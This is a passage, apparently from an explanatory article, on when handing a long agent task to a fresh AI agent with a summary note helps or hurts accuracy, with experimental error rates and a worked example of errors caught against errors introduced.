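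A separate comparison shows the benefit of a fresh start more directly. After 12 transactions, the agent handled the next five either in the same conversation or in a new one that began with a note. It failed on 5.2% of transactions in the same conversation and 2.0% in the new one, even though the note contained less information than the conversation. These figures exclude percentage fees, because an earlier mistake in the balance makes every later fee wrong too.

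The notes in this experiment were unusually good because the researchers knew what the next agent would need. They asked for the balance, any money on hold, and the last 12 transactions, and no transaction referred to anything older. In Liu's experiment with hidden rules, nobody knew which observations would matter, and the chains of agents did worse than a single agent with its full history. So a handoff is safer when the task has a known state that fits in the note. An engineer could let an agent hand over after it has reproduced the double charge and written down how, but not while it is still collecting clues it can't explain.

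Sometimes there is a simpler remedy than a handoff. In an earlier test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between an instruction and an arithmetic problem. The model's arithmetic error rate rose only from 5.5% with no extra text to 6.0% with the most, but the share of answers that left out the requested final line rose from 0% to 25.5%. Repeating the instruction next to the problem would probably fix most of that, without a handoff's risk of losing other information.

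A new person or agent may also notice a mistake that the old one had stopped seeing. Suppose the sender's work contains a serious error in 10% of cases, and a receiver notices 30% of those errors. The handoff then removes three errors per 100 cases. If it also distorts a critical item in 3% of cases, the benefit and the harm cancel out. A check that catches 80% of the distortions leaves 0.6 per 100 cases, so the handoff removes more errors than it adds.

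The handoff note can weaken this benefit by passing on the sender's assumptions. In *Handoff Debt*, the successor solved some tasks with the files alone but failed them when it also had a note or log. This happened on 4 to 10 of the 181 tasks, depending on the model and the type of note or log. Chance could explain some of these failures, since each condition ran only once per task, and the reverse happened more often. But KC and Budathoki also saw successors trust the first agent's interpretation and continue an unproductive approach. As with an AI draft, it helps to look at the evidence before reading the note.
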